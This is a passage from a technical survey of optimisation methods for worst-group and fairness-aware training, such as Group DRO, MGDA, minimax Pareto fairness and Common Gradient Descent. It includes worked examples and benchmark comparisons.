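Adding a constant to one group's loss can change which group is the worst, but it leaves the group's gradient, and therefore MGDA's step, unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues use such constants to adjust for group size. They add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples, because small groups tend to do worse on test data than on training data. On Waterbirds, the best value was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. For networks trained with a strong penalty on large parameters,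 the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### A step that uses both losses and gradients

A method can use both kinds of information by predicting each group's loss after the step. To first order, moving the parameters by $d$ changes group $i$'s loss to $\ell_i + \nabla\ell_i\cdot d$. The linearised minimax step makes the largest of these predictions as small as possible, with a penalty on the distance moved:

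$$\min_d \; \max_i \; \big(\ell_i + \nabla\ell_i\cdot d\big) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|d\|^2.$$

This is the problem that defines MGDA's direction with the current losses added and a step size $\eta$ in the penalty. The dual follows in the same way as MGDA's. For fixed weights the best step is $d = -\eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$. Substituting this back gives

$$\max_w \; \sum_i w_i\ell_i - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big\|\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|^2.$$

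Without the second term, the best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the largest loss, which Group DRO's weights move towards. Without the first term, the best weights are those that give the shortest combination of the gradients, as in MGDA. The step size $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms, so a small $\eta$ gives a step close to Group DRO's and a large $\eta$ gives a direction close to MGDA's.

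In the two-group example, with weight $w$ on the minority, the dual objective is

$$0.2 + 1.3w - \frac{\eta}{2}\big(1 + (3w-2)^2\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 2/3 + 0.144/\eta$, capped at 1. The table shows the result for several values of $\eta$, with the step divided by $\eta$ to make the directions easy to compare.

| $\eta$ | Minority's weight | Direction | Majority's loss changes at | Minority's loss changes at |
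|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 or less | 1 | (1, −1) | +1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | (1, −0.87) | +0.73 | −1.87 |
| 1 | 0.81 | (1, −0.43) | −0.13 | −1.43 |
| 10 | 0.68 | (1, −0.04) | −0.91 | −1.04 |
| Very large (MGDA) | 0.67 | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The cut-off is at 0.43 because a step of $\eta(1, -1)$ brings the minority's predicted loss to $1.5 - 2\eta$ and the majority's to $0.2 + \eta$. The minority remains the worst group as long as $\eta$ is below $1.3/3$, or about 0.43, so there is no reason to give the majority any weight. With $\eta = 1$, both groups have positive weight and both predicted losses are 0.07. In general, the groups with positive weight end up with equal predicted losses, whereas MGDA gives them equal gains.

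The step also avoids MGDA's difficulty with a nearly fitted majority. In that version of the example, MGDA gives the minority a weight of 0.07, while the linearised step with $\eta = 1$ gives it 0.72.

Choosing $\eta$ is harder in practice. If it equals the learning rate, say 0.001, the majority in the original example gets no weight until the two losses are within 0.003 of each other, so the method nearly always trains on the worst group alone. A workaround is to compute the step with a larger $\eta$ and then multiply the step by a small number. With $\eta = 1$ and a multiplier of 0.01, the minority's loss falls from 1.5 to 1.486 and the majority's from 0.2 to 0.199. But $\eta$ has no natural value, because it weighs losses against squared gradient lengths, and gradient size depends on the network.

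The gradients of the other groups are most useful when losses are tied. *Novel reformulations and efficient algorithms for the generalized trust region subproblem* (2017) illustrates this with the functions $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2^2$, which are equal wherever $x_1 = 0.5$. At the point $(0.5, 0.1)$, their gradients are $(1, 0.2)$ and $(-1, 0.2)$. A step against either gradient lowers one function but raises the other, so the maximum rises. A short step against their average, $(0, 0.2)$, lowers both. The linearised step takes this direction because the first term of the dual is constant when the losses are equal, so the step points the same way as MGDA's.

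A method that always trains on the worst group would keep switching between two groups whose losses are nearly tied. This may be why Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier Group DRO algorithm, which picked the worst group at each iteration, unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm reduces this problem by updating the group weights gradually, so two groups that alternate as the worst both keep substantial weight.

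### Where the step comes from

The linearised step is much older than Group DRO. Polak, Qi and Sun (1999), in *First-Order Algorithms for Generalized Semi-Infinite Min-Max Problems*, build on what they call the Pshenichnyi-Pironneau-Polak minimax algorithm, which repeats this step with a search for a suitable step length. *A Globally Convergent Quadratic Approximation for Inequality Constrained Minimax Problems* credits the direction calculation to Pshenichnyi's method of linearisation, citing a 1975 book by Pshenichnyi and Danilin. Pironneau and Polak's contribution dates from 1972.

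Polak and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex functions with bounded curvature, the gap between the current maximum and its lowest possible value shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In *On the Convergence of the Pshenichnyi-Pironneau-Polak Minimax Algorithm*, Polak (2008) proves convergence for a version that uses only the functions close to the maximum. Applied to group losses, this version would skip the backward pass for every group whose loss is well below the largest.

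Xu and Xuan (2018), in *Nonlinear Regression without i.i.d. Assumption*, apply the step to groups of training data, with $\eta = 1$. They solve the dual and then halve the step until the largest loss falls. They prove that a short enough move along any nonzero step lowers the largest loss. A zero step would leave the largest predicted loss unchanged, so if the best step is nonzero, it must lower that loss, by at least $\|d\|^2/(2\eta)$. The guarantee covers only the largest loss, and smaller group losses can rise.

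Their experiments provide little evidence about spurious correlations. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned to detect eyeglasses in 20,000 CelebA portraits. The portraits formed 20 groups, and the 5% with eyeglasses were all in the same group. The groups differed by class, with no separate spurious attribute. Average accuracy was 74.5% for the minimax method and 41.8% for average-loss training. These figures are hard to interpret, since always answering "no eyeglasses" would be right for 93.5% of the full dataset.

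### Two kinds of stationary point

The linearised step is zero when no small move can lower the largest loss to first order. Such points are *minimax stationary*. To compare them with Pareto stationary points, write $M$ for the largest group loss and subtract the dual objective from it:

$$\min_w \; \sum_i w_i\,(M - \ell_i) + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big\|\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|^2.$$

Pee and Royset use the negative of this minimum, with $\eta = 1$, to test for optimality. This value is zero at every local minimum of the largest loss. Neither term can be negative, so the minimum is zero only if some set of weights makes both terms zero. The first term is zero only when all the weight is on groups whose loss equals $M$, and the second only when the weighted gradients sum to zero.

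The second condition is Pareto stationarity, so every minimax stationary point is also Pareto stationary. A Pareto stationary point may not be minimax stationary, because the weights that cancel the gradients may be partly or wholly on groups with low losses.

A counterexample has a single parameter $\theta$, a majority loss of $\theta^2$ and a minority loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. The gradients are $2\theta$ and $2(\theta-1)$. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the gradients cancel when the majority has weight $1-\theta$ and the minority has weight $\theta$, so every point in this range is Pareto stationary. These points are also Pareto optimal, since moving either way raises one of the losses. Only $\theta = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.25, is minimax stationary.

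If the majority makes up 95% of the data, average-loss training on this problem ends at $\theta = 0.05$, where the loss is 0.0025 for the majority and 0.9025 for the minority. MGDA does not move from there. Group DRO and the linearised step both move towards $\theta = 0.5$, which cuts the minority's loss to 0.25 but raises the average loss from about 0.05 to 0.25.

MGDA cannot improve any model that exactly minimises the average loss, because such a model is Pareto optimal and therefore Pareto stationary. It can help the minority only by changing the course of training before it reaches such a model.

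Sagawa and colleagues show that, for convex losses, minimising a weighted sum of the group losses with well-chosen fixed weights can replace Group DRO, although finding those weights means solving the minimax problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist, even though a minimax solution is still a stationary point of some weighted sum. In their counterexample with two data points, the minimax solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives 1.0 whatever the weights.

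### When a high loss comes from label noise

A group can have a high loss because the model has much left to learn about it, or because its labels are partly random. The loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Consider a group with two classes in which a random 20% of the labels are wrong. Unless a classifier memorises the wrong labels, the best it can do is give each example's recorded label an 80% chance of matching the true class. Its mean cross-entropy loss is then

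$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

If noisy labels keep one group's loss at 0.50 and a second group has clean labels and a loss of 0.4, Group DRO shifts its weight towards the noisy group, although the model can only learn more from the clean one. Lowering the clean group's loss from 0.4 to zero would not improve the objective, because the largest loss would still be 0.50. When two models have the same largest loss, minimax Pareto methods prefer the one with the lower loss on the other group. A large network can still lower the noisy group's training loss by memorising the wrong labels, but this does not help on new examples.

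MGDA has the same difficulty for a different reason. Once the noisy group reaches its lowest achievable loss, its gradient is zero, so the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. The linearised step is also zero, because the group with the largest loss has zero gradient. Training with equal weights would continue to lower the clean group's loss.

Subtracting 0.50 from the noisy group's loss before taking the maximum would fix the problem for Group DRO and the linearised step, but the lowest achievable loss of a real group is rarely known. Piratla and colleagues instead raise a group's weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to those of the other groups.

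## Choosing among Pareto-optimal trade-offs between groups

MGDA stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, so its solution depends on the starting point. In the earlier one-parameter example, with losses of $\theta^2$ for the majority and $(\theta-1)^2$ for the minority, every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal. MGDA moves from $\theta=-1$ to $\theta=0$, where the minority's loss is 1, but from $\theta=2$ it moves to $\theta=1$, where the majority's loss is 1.

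Weighting the objectives beforehand does not control which trade-off MGDA reaches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, ran MGDA with ten sets of weights on a standard two-objective test problem, and it still ended at arbitrary points. Choosing a particular trade-off therefore requires a separate rule.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

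Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the model with the smallest maximum group loss among the Pareto-optimal models $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{P}}\;\max_g\;\ell_g(\theta).$$

Without the restriction to $\mathcal{P}$, this is the Group DRO objective. The restriction matters when several models tie for the smallest maximum group loss. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, state that every minimax solution is Pareto optimal if the group losses are convex, which would make the restriction unnecessary. The convex losses $1+u^2$ and $v^2$ are a counterexample. The point $u=0$, $v=1$ reaches the smallest maximum, 1, but moving to $v=0$ lowers the second loss without changing the first. The statement holds if every loss is strictly convex in all the parameters.

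The minimax Pareto rule also avoids harming better-off groups for no benefit. Suppose noise keeps one group's loss at 0.5 or above, while another group can reach 0.2 without affecting the first. Requiring equal losses would raise the second group's loss to at least 0.5 without helping the first. Martinez and colleagues prove that any model with equal group losses does no better on any group than the minimax Pareto model. If a Pareto-optimal model has equal group losses, it is the minimax Pareto model.

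With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest maximum loss also has the smallest gap between the losses. With three groups, the two criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose the only Pareto-optimal models are A, with losses (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), and B, with losses (0.55, 0.30, 0.35). B has the smaller gap between its best and worst groups, 0.25 instead of 0.40, but A is the minimax choice because its worst loss is lower.

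### Searching for the right weights

Martinez and colleagues find their solution by minimising a weighted sum of the group losses and adjusting the weights. This works if some weights lead to the solution, and they prove that such weights exist for every Pareto-optimal model under two conditions. The loss must be convex in the predictions, as cross-entropy is, and averaging the predictions of two models in the class must give another model in the class. The theorem requires positive weights and needs a small correction to allow zero, because in the one-parameter example only a minority weight of zero leads to $\theta=0$.

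The conditions concern a network's predictions, so the theorem can apply to neural networks even though their losses are not convex in the parameters. Martinez and colleagues argue that networks satisfy the second condition because they can approximate any function. That is plausible for very large networks, but representing the average of two networks' predictions generally requires a network twice as wide. Training may also fail to find the minimum of the weighted sum.

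Their search algorithm, APStar, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the weighted sum and record its largest group loss as the target.
2. Find the groups whose current loss is at or above the target.
3. Shift some weight to these groups, shared equally, and take it from all groups in proportion to their current weights.
4. Retrain. If the largest loss is now below the target, it becomes the new target. Otherwise make the next shift smaller.
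5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

In the one-parameter example, a minority weight of $w$ gives $\theta=w$. Average-loss training with 5% minority data starts the search at $w=0.05$, where the largest loss is 0.90. If the first shift moves half the weight, $w$ becomes 0.525 and the largest loss, now the majority's, falls to 0.276. Another shift of half overshoots to $w=0.26$, and the minority's loss rises to 0.54. The algorithm then reduces the shift to a third, which gives $w=0.508$ and a largest loss of 0.258, close to the optimum of 0.25. The drawback is that every round trains a model, whereas Group DRO adjusts its weights during a single training run.

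Martinez and colleagues' largest gains were in predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They split patients by age, ethnicity and outcome into eight groups, each with between 0.4% and 57% of the data. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Average | Unweighted mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
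| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement on the worst group, and the weight search adds another 5.8 points. On skin-lesion images grouped by seven diagnoses, the worst group's Brier score (a squared error between predicted probabilities and labels, so lower is better) was 1.38 for average-loss training, 0.64 for equal sampling and 0.56 for the minimax Pareto model. On income prediction with men and women as groups, the method made almost no difference. With logistic regression, accuracy for men, the worse-off group, rose from 80.5% to 81.0%.

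### Weighted sums and weighted maxima

When the conditions for the theorem fail, minimising a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal models. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. For any weights that sum to 1, the third model has a weighted sum of 0.6, while at least one of the others has 0.5 or less. No weights therefore select the third model, although its worst-group loss is the lowest. It lies on a non-convex part of the front, above the line between the other two.

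Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;w_g\,(\ell_g(\theta)-z_g),$$

where $z_g$ is a reference value, usually at or just below the lowest loss group $g$ can reach. With equal weights it selects the third model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, cite a 1983 theorem that a model is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when it solves this problem for some weights. As Liu and colleagues point out, Group DRO is the special case with equal weights and reference values of zero. On their test problem, weighted sums found only the two ends of the front, while the Tchebycheff method found points all along it.

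The weights are also easier to interpret. If the weighted losses can be equal, they usually are at the solution, so giving the minority twice the majority's weight makes its loss half the majority's (with $z_g=0$). In the one-parameter example, this gives losses of 0.34 for the majority and 0.17 for the minority. A weighted sum with the same weights gives 0.44 and 0.11, and the ratio would differ on another problem.

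The drawback is that the maximum has a kink wherever the worst group changes. For convex losses, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum of the weighted losses with the smooth function that Pee and Royset analysed. With $K$ groups and sharpness $p$, this function exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log K)/p$. Liu and colleagues instead update the weights gradually, as Group DRO does, and average only those models from the training run that no other model in the run dominates.

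### Maximin relative improvement

The minimax rule compares raw losses, which is questionable when some groups are harder to predict than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of its possible improvement each group gets. Let $\ell_g^0$ be the group's loss under a simple baseline, such as a constant prediction, and $\ell_g^*$ its lowest loss under any model in the class. The relative improvement is

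$$\rho_g(\theta)=\frac{\ell_g^0-\ell_g(\theta)}{\ell_g^0-\ell_g^*},$$

and the rule picks the model that makes the smallest $\rho_g$ as large as possible.

The formula comes from bargaining theory, with groups as the players and the baseline as the outcome if they fail to agree. For two groups it gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the only rule that meets four requirements:

- The result is Pareto optimal.
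- Swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
- Rescaling a group's loss, or adding a constant to it, does not change the choice.
- Enlarging the model class does not hurt a group if the other group's best possible loss stays the same.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are more than two groups. Han and colleagues weaken the fourth and break ties by maximising the second-smallest improvement, then the third-smallest, and so on. If the baseline belongs to the model class, their rule never leaves a group worse off than the baseline.

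The table compares the choice with that of the minimax rule in the one-parameter example, with 0.5 added to the minority's loss to represent label noise and a baseline loss of 1 for both groups. It also includes minimax regret, which minimises the largest difference $\ell_g-\ell_g^*$.

| Rule | $\theta$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Majority's relative improvement | Minority's relative improvement |
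|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% | 88% |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 50% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 66% | 66% |

The minimax rule gives up much of the majority's accuracy to compensate for noise that no model can remove. Relative improvement gives up less but leaves the minority with a higher loss.

Han and colleagues tested the rule on 2018 US census data, using linear models to predict income from one feature at a time. They covered two groupings (sex and race), four features and 50 states. In 26% of the 400 combinations, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimax regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, while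 the new rule gave 57% for both because it is defined to make these percentages equal. Han and colleagues leave large networks, which can fit all their training data, as an open problem.

The rule is less useful on datasets like Waterbirds, where each group contains a single class. A classifier that always predicts a group's class has zero loss on that group, so $\ell_g^*$ is zero for every group and doesn't measure difficulty. The rule then depends only on the baseline. Predicting each class at its training frequency gives a loss of 1.46 on waterbirds and 0.26 on landbirds, so equal relative improvement would allow waterbird groups more than five times the loss of landbird groups. If the baseline instead gives each class a probability of 1/2, every group has the same starting loss, and the rule again becomes the minimax rule.

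### Selecting by a fairness measure

Tanji and colleagues let the user choose the criterion. Their method, BADR, searches for the group weights whose trained model scores best on a chosen unfairness measure $F$:

$$\min_w\;F(\theta_w)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta_w\text{ minimises}\;\sum_g w_g\,\ell_g(\theta).$$

This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The more common approach adds an unfairness penalty to the average loss, but this can produce dominated models. On three employment datasets, Tanji and colleagues found that models trained with such a penalty moved well away from the Pareto front. BADR changes only the weights, so the penalty never moves the model off the front.

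Solving the inner problem afresh for every set of weights would be slow. BADR instead updates three things at each step:

1. It takes one gradient step on the model's weighted loss.
2. It updates an auxiliary vector $v$, which tracks how $F$ responds when the trained model shifts.
3. It changes each group's weight according to the inner product of $v$ with that group's gradient, which estimates how fast $F$ rises with the weight, and then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one.

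The convergence proof requires strongly convex losses, so it does not apply to ordinary neural networks, and it guarantees only a stationary point for the weights. Tanji and colleagues found that $F$ often has several local minima along the front.

BADR's choice can differ from the minimax rule's, depending on $F$. If $F$ is the variance of the group losses, BADR would choose model B in the earlier three-group example, because its variance is 0.012 against 0.029 for A. Other measures don't use losses. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often the model makes a positive prediction in each group. It would make no sense for the four Waterbirds groups, since a good classifier should predict "waterbird" far more often for waterbirds than for landbirds.

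On 102 employment and commuting datasets, with men and women as groups, BADR had an average unfairness of 0.295, against 0.337 for minimax training and 0.343 for equal weights. This measure of individual fairness penalises different predictions for people from different groups who have similar outcomes. Test accuracy was 76.3% for BADR and minimax training and 76.4% for equal weights. BADR's lower unfairness is unsurprising because only BADR minimises this measure directly, but the results show that models with similar accuracy can differ in individual fairness. The experiments used only linear models and did not test spurious correlations.

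### Whether the groups conflict at all

These rules give different answers only if the Pareto front has more than one point. For unlimited data and a fully flexible model, Martinez and colleagues derive the best prediction for given group weights:

$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,p(x\mid g)\,p(y\mid x,g)}{\sum_g w_g\,p(x\mid g)}.$$

This is an average of the groups' label probabilities for input $x$, with more weight on groups where $x$ is common. If the label probabilities are the same in every group, the group weights cancel and one model is best for every group. The same happens if the input reveals the group, because only one term of the average remains. In both cases the front is a single point and all the rules choose it, though the groups' losses there may still differ.

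A spurious correlation alone need not create a lasting trade-off between group losses. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals the label in the majority group but has the opposite sign in the minority group. A linear classifier with weight $a$ on the core feature and $b$ on the spurious feature has a margin of $a+b$ on the majority and $a-b$ on the minority, and its loss on each group is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. Setting $b=0$ and raising $a$ brings both losses as close to zero as desired.

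Suppose the model's capacity is limited by the constraint $a^2+b^2\le 1$, much as it would be by a strong penalty on large parameters. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, both losses are 0.31. The majority's loss is lowest at $a=b=0.71$, where it is 0.22 and the minority's is 0.69, so using the spurious feature now helps the majority at the minority's expense.

**Label noise.** If a random 20% of Waterbirds labels were wrong and the groups were based on the recorded labels, about 211 photographs of waterbirds on water would be placed in the landbirds-on-water group, which would keep only about 147 of its own 184 images. Most of that minority group would then be mislabelled. To lower the loss on the mislabelled photographs, the classifier would have to predict a low probability of "waterbird" for waterbirds on water, which would raise the loss on the correctly labelled group. Giving the minority group more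 weight would therefore push the classifier towards the wrong answer on these photographs.

The true relation between input and label can differ between groups. If the correct prediction for the same input is 0 in one group and 1 in another, squared error gives the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$ from the one-parameter example. More data or a larger network cannot remove this conflict unless the input shows which group an example belongs to.

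Waterbirds seems closest to the first case. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on average loss fitted every training image, so the group losses hardly conflict at the end of training. A trade-off can reappear when early stopping or a strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, as in the runs where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy but somewhat lowered average accuracy.

Even when the front is a single point, MGDA may stop short of it, as in the earlier example with losses $u^2$ and $(v-1)^2$.

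## Weighting groups by how much their gradients help the others

Group DRO sets its weights without regard to how training on one group affects the others. Piratla and colleagues proposed Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which gives a group more weight if training on it lowers the other groups' losses too.

### Deriving the weight update

Suppose the next step trains on group $j$ alone, with step size $\eta$. To first order, the total of the group losses becomes

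$$\sum_i \ell_i(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_j)\approx\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\ell_j\cdot\sum_i\nabla\ell_i.$$

The best group to train on is therefore the one whose gradient has the largest inner product with the sum of all the groups' gradients. The sum includes each group's gradient once, so small groups matter as much as large ones.

Picking a single group at each step would be erratic, since gradients from small batches are noisy. CGD instead keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually. Write $s_i=\nabla\ell_i\cdot\sum_j\nabla\ell_j$ for group $i$'s score. The new weights maximise

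$$\sum_i w_i s_i-\frac{1}{\eta_w}\,\mathrm{KL}(w,w^{\text{old}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. The solution is

$$w_i=\frac{w_i^{\text{old}}\exp(\eta_w s_i)}{\sum_k w_k^{\text{old}}\exp(\eta_w s_k)}.$$

This is Group DRO's update with the score in place of the loss. The model then takes a step against the weighted sum of the group gradients.

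In the two-group example, the gradients are $(-1,-2)$ for the majority and $(-1,1)$ for the minority, which sum to $(-2,-1)$. The majority's score is 4 and the minority's is 1, so the rule favours the majority. With $\eta_w=0.1$ and fixed gradients, each update multiplies the ratio of the majority's weight to the minority's by $e^{0.3}$, about 1.35. Starting from equal weights, the majority's weight passes two thirds at the third update, and from then on the minority's loss rises. As the majority's weight approaches 1, the step approaches $(1,2)$, which raises the minority's loss at a rate of 1, compared with 0.85 under average-loss training.

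The majority has the higher score only because its gradient is longer. With two groups, each group's score is the squared length of its gradient plus the inner product of the two gradients. That inner product is the same for both groups, so it doesn't affect their relative weights.

### The version used in practice

Gradient lengths vary widely between networks and over the course of training, which makes this rule unstable and $\eta_w$ hard to tune. For the experiments, Piratla and colleagues keep each gradient's direction but set its length to the square root of the group's loss. The score becomes

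$$s_i=\sum_j\sqrt{\ell_i\ell_j}\,\cos(\nabla\ell_i,\nabla\ell_j).$$

The rescaled gradients affect only the group weights, and the model update still uses the ordinary gradients. The rationale for the square root is that a smooth loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum with zero loss, so the length of its gradient grows with the square root of the loss. Piratla and colleagues also tried other powers and found that the square root worked well.

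A gradient's cosine with itself is 1, so each score contains the group's own loss. With exactly two groups, the scores are

$$s_1=\ell_1+\sqrt{\ell_1\ell_2}\cos\varphi,\qquad s_2=\ell_2+\sqrt{\ell_1\ell_2}\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The cross terms are equal and cancel when the weights are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves exactly Group DRO's update. In the two-group example the scores are 0.03 for the majority and 1.33 for the minority. They differ by 1.3, as the losses do. Changing the gradient lengths has therefore reversed the preference, from the majority to the minority, but the gradients no longer influence the weights at all.

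CGD differs from Group DRO only when there are at least three groups. If we add a third group with gradient $(-2,0)$ and a loss of 1.2, the scores become 0.25 for the majority, 2.28 for the minority and 2.37 for the third group. Group DRO would favour the minority, which has the largest loss, while CGD slightly favours the third group. Training on the third group lowers all three losses because it adds weight only to the core feature.

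### What the convergence theorem covers

Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD finds a point where the gradient of the *mean* group loss has length at most $\varepsilon$, in a number of updates that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The theorem assumes that the group losses have bounded gradients and that their mean is smooth and bounded, and it gives no guarantee about the worst group.

The difference matters if one group is harder than the other. In the one-parameter example with label noise in the minority, the mean is lowest at $\theta=0.5$, but the minimax solution is at $\theta=0.75$.

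The theorem also applies only to the raw inner-product rule. On this two-group problem the practical version is equivalent to Group DRO, so it moves towards $\theta=0.75$, where the gradient of the mean loss is not zero. The proof bounds the average squared gradient over a whole run, so it does not rule out single steps that raise the mean loss, although Piratla and colleagues describe CGD as lowering it monotonically.

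### Three synthetic tests

To show where Group DRO's weights go wrong, Piratla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three small problems with three groups each.

In the label-noise test, a random 20% of the labels in one large group are wrong. A linear model cannot memorise them, so this group always has the largest loss and Group DRO trains on it alone. CGD spreads its weight more widely across the groups.

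In the second test, each group has a different correct classifier, rotated by 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle classifier works best across the three groups together. Group DRO splits its weight between the two outer groups, one of which has only two examples, while CGD trains mostly on the middle group.

In the third test, a spurious feature equals the label in one large group, matches it only 60% of the time in a second large group, and equals the opposite of the label in the small group. Group DRO balances the first large group against the small group, while CGD puts most of its weight on the second large group, where the feature is nearly useless for predicting the label.

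| Test | Group sizes | Worst test loss, Group DRO | Worst test loss, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 450, 450, 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotated classifiers | 499, 499, 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Spurious feature | 490, 490, 20 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

A classifier that gives both labels a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 on every group. Group DRO does no better than that in the last two tests, probably because it puts about half its weight on a group with 2 or 20 examples, whose training loss poorly predicts its test loss. CGD can beat Group DRO in these tests, but they don't show that its gradient scores are the reason, because they don't include a comparison with equal group weights, which would reduce the same problem without any gradient information.

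The differences were smaller in versions of the three tests that used handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 network. CGD's worst-group accuracy was higher by 2.9 points with label noise, 4.4 with rotated digits and 1.4 with a spurious colour.

### Results on the benchmarks

Piratla and colleagues also compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST, the classifier must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. One class is red and the other blue, except in a minority of about 50 of the 50,000 training images, where the colours are swapped. The reweighting baseline gives small groups more weight according to a fixed formula. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

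| Dataset | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 7.2% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Waterbirds | 61.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | 45.2% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 69.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

CGD has the best result on three datasets and is level with Group DRO on MultiNLI. Its 3.9-point lead over Group DRO on CelebA is several times the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, reweighting comes within 2 points of CGD, and Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO, which is higher than either. On CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, CGD reached 69.1% and Group DRO 70.0%.

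The largest gain, on Colored MNIST, is also the least certain. The standard deviation between runs was 11.5 points for Group DRO and 5.9 for CGD. The number of groups is also unclear. Piratla and colleagues describe two in their text, a majority and a minority, but their summary of the datasets lists combinations of label and group, which would make four. If training used only two groups, both methods had the same weight update, and the 17-point gap must come from something else, such as tuning or chance.

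To save time, CGD computes its scores from the gradients of only the last three layers in the larger networks, including those for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Conflicts in earlier layers therefore do not affect the group weights. This may matter little on Waterbirds if Kirichenko and colleagues are right that the network overweights the background in its final layer.

### Removing the conflicting part of each gradient

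Researchers in multi-task learning have developed other rules for conflicting gradients. These also apply to group losses, with each group in the place of a task. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It works as follows:

1. Take one group's gradient and go through the other groups in random order.
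2. If the gradient conflicts with another group's, subtract the component that points against that group's gradient:

$$\nabla\ell_i\;\leftarrow\;\nabla\ell_i-\frac{\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j}{\|\nabla\ell_j\|^2}\,\nabla\ell_j.$$

3. Repeat for every group, always starting from the original gradients, and add up the results.

In the two-group example, the majority's gradient becomes $(-1.5,-1.5)$ and the minority's becomes $(-1.2,0.6)$. Each is perpendicular to the other group's original gradient, so neither part of the step changes the other group's loss to first order. The step is $(2.7,0.9)$, which lowers the majority's loss at a rate of 4.5 and the minority's at 1.8.

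When two gradients conflict at an angle $\varphi$, PCGrad gives group $i$ a gain of $\|\nabla\ell_i\|^2\sin^2\varphi$. The gains are therefore proportional to the squared gradient lengths, which favours the group with the longer gradient. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which concerns networks that solve physical equations, identifies this bias and removes part of it by scaling the projected gradients to length one before adding them. In the example, this changes the gains to 2.1 and 1.3, which are proportional to the gradient lengths.

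For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad with a small enough step size ends either at the minimum of their sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so PCGrad stops. In the one-parameter example, the gradients are opposed everywhere between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, so PCGrad, like MGDA, does not move there. Yu and colleagues argue that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because batch gradients are noisy.

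With three or more groups, PCGrad can still raise a group's loss, because removing a conflict with one group can bring back a conflict with another. *Recon* (2023) counted conflicts during multi-task training and found that methods like PCGrad reduced them only slightly in some cases and increased them in others.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on multi-task image classification, scene understanding and simulated robot control, where it improved on ordinary training. They did not test it on groups with a spurious correlation. *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) comes closer to that setting. It adapts PCGrad to the gradients of different image domains and uses PCGrad and Group DRO as baselines. Each objective corresponds to a separate source of images, not a combination of class and spurious attribute.

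### Staying close to the average gradient

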